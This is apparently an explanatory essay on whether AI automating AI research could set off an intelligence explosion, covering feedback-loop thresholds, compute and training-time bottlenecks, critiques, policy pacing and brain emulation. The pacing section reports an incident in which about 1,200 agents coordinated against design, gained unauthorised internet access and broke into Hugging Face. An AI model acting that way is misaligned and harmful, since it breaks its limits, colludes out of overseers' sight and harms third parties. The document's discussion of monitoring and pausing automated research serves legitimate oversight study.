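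The condition r > 1 applies to a laboratory where AI does all the research. No laboratory has reached that point, though the leading companies report moving towards it very rapidly. According to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

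The companies also test how well their models do research. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The latest models generally beat people at optimisation problems, such as making code run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. They do much worse at complicated debugging. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

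Tests from outside the companies are fewer, and their results are more mixed. In one early demonstration, an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which covers four attempts at autonomous research, is less encouraging. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it identified a range of weaknesses, both in coming up with ideas and in carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to settle much, but the trouble with execution matches the companies' own results on debugging.

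None of these figures measures how much faster research as a whole is going, and researchers' own estimates vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and cite an influential 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive.

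Self-reported productivity gains from AI are probably too high. If someone spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part four times as fast, the whole day's work goes only 1.6 times as fast. People also use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as a nicer chart or one more test, and may count all of that work as a gain. Even an accurate measure of personal productivity would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

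Counts of output have similar problems. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more lines don't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic also used its own models to estimate how much of the work AI had led, so the rise to 26% depends partly on how accurately those models assess AI's role.

The 100-fold rise in computing for OpenAI's coding agents is more persuasive in one respect, because the company had other uses for those chips. But the rise doesn't show how large the agents' contribution is. If their share started at 0.1%, for example, it is now 10%.

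### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while people still do part of the research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities, and progress accelerates in this way if the product is above 1.

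One of the three is r, the effect of research effort on algorithmic efficiency. They assume that efficiency has grown threefold a year, and that staff and computing for experiments have grown at about the same rate, so they set r at 1.

Another is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fit a line to the scores of many models, plotted against the natural logarithm of the computing used to train them, and assume that more efficient algorithms help as much as more computing does. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.

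There is almost no direct evidence about the last elasticity, the effect of capability on research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. The product of the three elasticities is above 1 if this one is larger than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. At that rate, 4.5 points would double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency as quickly as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

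For comparison, they roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If engineers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

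The 9% is a generous estimate because it depends on accepting the fourfold figure and counting a gain in people's productivity as a gain in total research effort. On these numbers, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, roughly half the increase needed to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

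The 15% figure is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because it depends on how quickly algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold improvement a year, with the two higher ones covering all stages of training. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. The table shows the threshold for each estimate if research effort still triples every year.

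| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6.3 times | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the growth rate that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold falls to the generous estimate of the actual gain. With the highest growth rate, the loop would already be self-sustaining if Anthropic's staff were right about their productivity. The error could just as easily be in the other direction, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year as companies add many AI agents to it. If effort were growing fivefold and efficiency only threefold, the threshold would be about 23%.

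The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year. Recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 17%, above the main threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the missing number that doesn't rely on what staff say about themselves. It multiplies two quantities to get the gain in research effort per point. The first is how many extra copies of a model a one-point improvement is worth. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and running models implies roughly 15% to 30% more copies. The second is the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, which indicates how much they contribute, because a company that spends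 sensibly will spend more on whatever contributes more. For the gain in research effort to reach 15% per point, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if a point is worth 30% more copies. If a point is worth only 15% more, it would have to spend slightly more than the entire budget, which is impossible.

No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think this share is probably still small compared with the shares for staff and experiments, so this method also puts the loop below the threshold, perhaps by a wider margin. However, the 2023 study is old, and its figures come from different tasks and models. The estimate would improve a good deal if each company published its share.

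Passing the threshold would not necessarily transform the economy. AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms and much less quickly at other work.

### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks arguments of this kind start with far too much confidence in growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far exceed ours.

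In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that claims like this need extraordinary evidence, and that a few suggestive considerations are not enough. He gives the example of world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

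Ord responds to this sort of example by arguing that a model of explosive growth can be useful without holding forever. It might fit well over a large range of capabilities before some limit takes over. That is a fair reply, but a defender of the model still has to say where the limit is. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

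Thorstad's best-supported objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and the industry compensated with far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

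*Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* reports that Bostrom took the intelligence of AI systems to have been doubling every 18 months, and inferred that improving them gets easier in proportion to their power. In Jones's equation, steady doubling from constant effort means that β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find. Any λ above zero then produces an explosion once AI does the research. Thorstad's reply to Bostrom is strong because he is right that the historical record contradicts the assumption that β is zero.

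The objection is much weaker against the models that economists now use, because they already include β. Acceleration depends on whether β is larger than λ, and falling research productivity doesn't settle that. In Thorstad's semiconductor example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose about 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. The ratio is about 5, so r in semiconductors was far above 1 even as ideas became much harder to find. This ratio counts spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes it higher than r for labour alone. Chips did not do the research themselves, but if the research workforce had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, progress would have accelerated.

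How much Thorstad's point about bottlenecks matters also depends on how large a change one has in mind. In his example, a tenth of the process can't be sped up, which limits the gain to a factor of ten. That would rule out growth towards infinity but still allow a year of AI progress in about five weeks. He adds that physical limits, such as the heat that chips produce and the cost of new factories, eventually stop every period of rapid growth. Those limits apply mainly to hardware, whereas the models above hold hardware fixed and consider only how far software can improve.

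Finally, he objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. If intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, a claim few people would accept.

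Some of this comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points has ten times the expected odds against the same opponent, so a straight line on a rating chart is an exponential rise in the odds. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues also assumes the kind of relationship Thorstad describes, since each doubling of effective compute adds the same 4.5 points. Acceleration is still possible if each point adds enough research effort. The objection is stronger against arguments that infer a million times more intelligence directly from a million times more computing.

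Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the older arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main support was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person does not. As Thorstad says, one case from the beginning of computing can't show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement, when the easy discoveries have already been made. It also isn't obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and the average person was small.

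The estimates of r have a milder version of the same problem. They come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew quickly. An intelligence explosion would need r to stay high with AI doing the research and computing power no longer growing quickly.

### What Chan and colleagues conclude

Chan and colleagues' paper has about 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper partly reviews its own authors' work. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration in which years of progress happen in months or less, a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

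They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway to a software-driven intelligence explosion" and that it is consistent with the existing evidence. They say the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set one off, but the gains from newer systems are likely approaching that level, and the rapid pace of automation suggests the gap will keep narrowing. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, of AI research and development within a few years. They do not say that an explosion is more likely than not.

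They acknowledge that the evidence for this is uneven. Based on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, they conclude that diminishing returns to research would probably not prevent an explosion. They find the evidence on computing mixed and have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They think data would be less of a constraint in AI research than in most fields, because an AI agent can change some code, see whether the resulting model improves and learn from the result, whereas in biology it might have to wait for laboratory results.

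Research tasks that AI can't do could become bottlenecks. A theoretical model by Davidson and others suggests that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome them, but there are no data on which tasks would take longest to automate. Cunningham and colleagues claim that current gains fall short of the threshold for acceleration, a result that is only as reliable as their calibration.

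In an illustrative calculation with r above 1, Chan and colleagues find that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed at the level of the central estimates and nothing else slowed progress. They use Ho and Whitfill's average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, so progress reaches ten times its initial speed after between eight and nine doublings.

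A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the output. Ord's account of the equation limits λ to 1 because people working at the same time get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and the ratio r stays the same, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last, and the speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. With a starting doubling time of 7.6 months as well as a λ of 1, it takes a little over three years. Efficiency would have to rise nearly 4,000-fold without r falling, up from about 360-fold in the original calculation. For comparison, the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years.

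## What limits the speed and size of an intelligence explosion

If r is above 1, fully automated research would accelerate unless something else held it back. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, have to wait while new models train, and will eventually run short of improvements to find. Governments and companies could also slow the research down on purpose.

### Chips for experiments

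Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model. If a laboratory multiplies its researchers by a thousand but keeps the same chips, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing for experiments. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thought can make up for missing experiments, for example through better designs or a more careful choice of what to test. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits how much research gets done, however many researchers the laboratory adds.

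Suppose that thought and experiments start out equally important, and a laboratory gets a thousand times as much thought with the same chips. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments, is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, it falls just short of doubling, even with a million times as much thought.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research input must exceed 1, which is the adjustment Ho and Whitfill made. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without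 any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that staff's share of spending fell.

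In the baseline specification, companies combine researchers with raw computing power. As computing power got cheaper, companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that it could replace researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is 2.58.

The alternative specification counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so a given amount of computing buys fewer of them as models grow. Models grew faster than computing got cheaper, and the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive relative to researchers, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

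The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The definitions may differ, but that ratio of nine to one is 27 times the assumed ratio of one to three. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimates from both versions could be wrong.

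The baseline result is also more fragile than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks all gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the baseline σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Both co-authored Cunningham's 2026 paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

A company could settle the matter with a randomised trial that gives its research teams different amounts of labour and experimental computing and compares their progress. The largest models are the same size for every team at any one time, so the trial would measure σ without anyone having to choose between the two specifications. It would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. One varies AI labour instead of human labour. The other asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing,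 or both. If managers expected 20% more progress from doubling either one, but 80% more from doubling both, the inputs would be complements, because two separate 20% gains would compound to only 44%. Even a good trial would test only a doubling of labour, though, and σ might be different for a thousandfold increase.

Better algorithms don't remove this bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments might remove it. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, and AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating could keep pushing the limit back. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but that they may learn little from such experiments about what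 works in ever larger models.

The computing needed for full-size training runs could also limit an intelligence explosion, even if laboratories could run unlimited experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computing multiplied by the lower of algorithmic quality and training computing. If training computing is 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but further improvement adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off. But one study they cite found that efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold in small ones, so some of the benefit seems to depend on the size of the run.

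### Work that doesn't divide or improve evenly

Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds no discoveries. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of technological progress have left out the ability to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. The exponent λ in these models already allows for some duplication, but only as a loss that is equally severe at every scale. If there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, an explosion also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit.

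AI will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls by 45%, and even making that process free would only cut the total in half. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress might accelerate sharply for a while and then stall until AI got better at improving the other parts.

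Work that only people can do is a similar obstacle. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of research tasks that require a human shrinks as AI becomes more advanced, and the outcome depends partly on how fast it shrinks. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so a lack of chips could prevent an explosion even if the model's conditions for one were met.

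### The time it takes to train a successor

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. A model can't help with research until it has been trained, so three-month runs allow at most four new models a year, however quickly the AI researchers think.

Laboratories could get around this to some extent by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, which takes much less time, or by using more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs. But the more of an efficiency gain they use to shorten a run, the less remains for training a better model. If efficiency rises fourfold, a laboratory can match its previous model in about three weeks, train for the full three months with four times the effective compute, or choose something in between. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either repeated post-training or more efficient algorithms can go.

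Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth could reach infinity in a finite time. He uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined that AI had taken over making computers faster. Each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

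Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because of training runs or chip production.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | — | 512 times |
| 6 years | — | 8,192 times |

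The two cases are identical for three years and nine months. After that, the one with a minimum grows exponentially, doubling four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. That is faster than the recent growth in effective compute, which has been about tenfold a year.

Ord proves a more general result. Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times can shrink towards zero too slowly to meet the first condition. If the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on, only about 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, and the total time grows without limit. Larger gains per generation can't compensate, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total.

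A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth is exponential only if each generation also improves on the last by the same factor. If capability started at 2 and squared every three months, for example, it would reach 65,536 after a year and have 78 digits after two. Ord considers a constant factor quite plausible. In that case, progress would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as improvements ran out.

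Almost nobody expects growth to literally reach infinity, so this result matters mainly for what people should measure. Capability that grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity, even though it would look as if it were heading there. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't settle which kind of growth is under way, and that how far generation times can fall is worth tracking. He also warns against taking comfort from the mathematics, because if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

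### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software while using existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, along with the mining and transport that supply them.

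Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in that order, with earlier ones still running when later ones start. This gives three types of explosion, depending on how many loops are needed for rapid, accelerating progress.

| Type of explosion | Loops it needs | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
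| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | About 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | All three | Years to build new factories | About 90% | 10^23 times, or 10^32 with all the sun's energy |

The percentages are rough judgements that assume AI has automated the work and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The chance of acceleration rises down the table because each type adds another source of improvement. Robots that build robots and factories are also less affected by diminishing returns, since twice as many robots can build roughly twice as much if there are enough raw materials. The explosions most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start, and the other two types would still be possible if the software loop failed. The types also differ in how widely they would spread power.

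New chips also need data centres to run in. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the very large data centre Colossus took only 122 days to build, but that one to two years is more typical. Meta's Hyperion, planned to use more than 1.5 gigawatts, will probably take four to five years. Robots might eventually shorten these times, but the first rounds of a hardware explosion would start with build times similar to these.

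**How far software could go.** The figure of 10^12 in the table comes from a comparison with the brain. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for human learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10^5-fold gain, and Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that a further 10^7-fold gain might be possible. Together these gains make 10^12, although the article's summary gives the total as 10^13. If the first such AI needed only 10^27 operations, the remaining room for improvement would be a hundred times smaller.

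A trillionfold gain equals about 12 years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. Forethought compares it to roughly four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A software explosion would be extraordinary because of how quickly it might produce that much progress. A full-stack explosion on Earth would equal 23 years of progress at the same tenfold annual rate.

Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that each doubling of cognitive research effort produces about 1.2 doublings of software progress, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This range leaves the speed of an intelligence explosion very uncertain. In Jones's equation, with λ at 1 and efficiency tripling every year when AI takes over the research, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about four years at 1.2, about 15 months at 3.6, and more than ten thousand years at 0.4. An initial jump in research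 speed would shorten all three times by the same factor.

Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. At that rate, software would go through its whole trillionfold range of improvement in 40 days. Daily doubling is hard to reconcile with three-month training runs, because each new model would need about 10^27 times the effective compute of the one before, far more than the entire range. Each generation would have to take days instead. If generations still took three months and each one doubled effective compute, covering the range would take about ten years.

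Forethought finds it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would fade after a thousandfold gain, with slower explosions that also involve hardware following later. In another scenario, software and chip technology are never enough to accelerate progress on their own, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. Limits on chips and training time make both scenarios more plausible than a software explosion that continues uninterrupted to the limits of software.

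### Slowing it down on purpose

Some resistance already exists, though its aim isn't to control AI research. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They add that even small obstacles to selling AI would reduce the revenue that pays for more computing. Such friction matters most for the hardware loops, because a software explosion could run on chips that companies already own.

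Proposals to pace AI development therefore focus on research inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making further development conditional on safety measures such as close monitoring of automated research, or limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They also propose closer oversight of the data centres that run automated research, with prepared ways to pause particular jobs. Some tests would have to run on isolated networks, partly because of an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately instead coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

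Ord lists similar options, including monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels, and bans on some forms of self-improvement. His analysis also suggests why a rule about timing alone would be weak. If a regulator required six months between generations and each one doubled capability, growth would be fourfold a year instead of sixteenfold. But a company could make each step larger in response, which would give everyone else fewer chances to learn from systems of intermediate ability. A workable limit would therefore have to cover the size of the steps as well.

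Any such limit depends on knowing what is happening inside AI companies, since they use their newest systems internally first. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues would also have them report how much research their AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would also help settle the dispute about computing for experiments.

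The main difficulty is that a company or country that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't, so Chan and colleagues also call for ways to verify that others are keeping to an agreement. They acknowledge that slower progress would delay medical and other benefits, and that a government could misuse these powers by holding back every company except a favoured one. They argue that the preparations have to be made before an explosion starts, because it would move faster than normal policymaking.

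## Routes that start from the human brain: emulation, genetic selection and implants

The routes that start from the human brain would matter most if learning systems stall before they can do research as well as people. Emulation, which copies a particular brain into software, is the hardest of these routes, but it has more potential than genetic selection or implants because the owners of the copy could speed it up and make more of it.

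### Scanning, interpreting and simulating a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, sets out a three-step roadmap for emulating a human brain.

The first is scanning, which would destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each one. Workshop participants thought the images would need to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

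Next, software lines up the images of the slices, traces each neuron (nerve cell) from one slice to the next, and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. It also estimates each cell's type and each synapse's strength.

Finally, a computer runs the resulting model by repeatedly updating the state of every component according to local rules. A simulated body and environment supply the model with sensations and respond to its commands.

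Brain emulation could work without anyone understanding how the brain produces intelligence, just as a program can run an old video game on a modern computer by reproducing what each instruction did on the original machine.

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event, or report that it didn't.

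The plan also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some level don't matter for behaviour. Computers have this property, since engineers can predict what a program will do from its ones and zeros without tracking individual electrons, but turbulent water lacks it, because tiny eddies grow and change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. However, brains work reliably despite a good deal of random noise, which suggests that they don't depend on the exact position of every molecule.

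### Levels of detail and the computing they need

Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. The roadmap estimates the computing needed to run a human brain in real time at several levels of detail, and when a million dollars would first buy that much computing. It gives an earlier date, which assumes that costs fall as fast as they had for supercomputers, and a later one, which uses the slower trend for ordinary computers.

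| What the software tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 to 2023 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 | 2048 to 2093 |
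| Every molecule | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

The row for individual neurons assumes 10^15 connections, each needing ten operations a thousand times a second. That comes to 10^19 operations a second, ten times the roadmap's figure. Sandberg and Bostrom offer these only as rough orders of magnitude, and say that a factor of ten moves the dates by about five years.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected brain emulation to require a level of detail somewhere between individual neurons and small molecules. Modeling small molecules would take ten million times as much computing power as modeling individual neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modeling electrical currents is enough.

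Hardware now looks like a smaller problem than it did in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons takes about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A current AI processor is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the emulation would need four to seven. At the same memory per neuron, emulating a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 processors, a small fraction of the number in a large AI data centre. Moving signals between that many processors quickly enough would be harder than doing the arithmetic.

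### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. The first complete one, published in 1986, described the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. It took 15 years, much of it spent marking printed micrographs with coloured pens. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. The best models reproduce crawling and some simple responses to the surroundings. Separate models trained on recordings can predict the worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds.

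One reason is that the map doesn't give the strength of each connection. Electron microscopes show the size of a synapse, which hints at its strength, but they reveal very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine that strength. Modellers have to guess these values or adjust them until the output looks right, and many combinations may fit.

Neurons also send chemical signals outside the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can diffuse past the synapses and change how distant cells behave, over seconds to hours. In one experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often took different paths from those expected from the wiring.

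A scan of a dead brain also lacks the brain's learning rules. It shows the results of past learning but not how new experiences would change the brain. An emulation with fixed connections might keep its old skills but be unable to learn a new job or remember yesterday's instructions, which would make it a poor researcher.

Recording living brains would fill some of these gaps, but no method has yet captured every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Recording falls further behind microscopy in larger brains, because microscopes can work on preserved tissue for years, whereas recordings must be made while the animal is alive and without damaging it too much. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the results to larger brains. The proposal is sensible, but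 nobody knows whether rules learned from flies and fish would be accurate enough for a human cortex.

### Maps and recordings so far

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Female brain, male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
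| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Small areas, in patients |

The newest complete map covers the male fruit fly's central nervous system. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the joint work of the Janelia research campus, Google and other partners. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. The cord matters for emulation because it turns the brain's commands into movements. Researchers are now working towards mapping ten cubic millimetres of the mouse brain, about 2% of its volume.

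Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people check the computer's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion.

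AI has already made checking cheaper. Newer tracing software makes at most a tenth as many errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues say checking now costs about as much as imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre volumes. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would drop to around $400–600 million. At the same price per neuron, a human brain would still cost $500 billion or more, and the raw images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

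### The fly that Eon Systems said it uploaded

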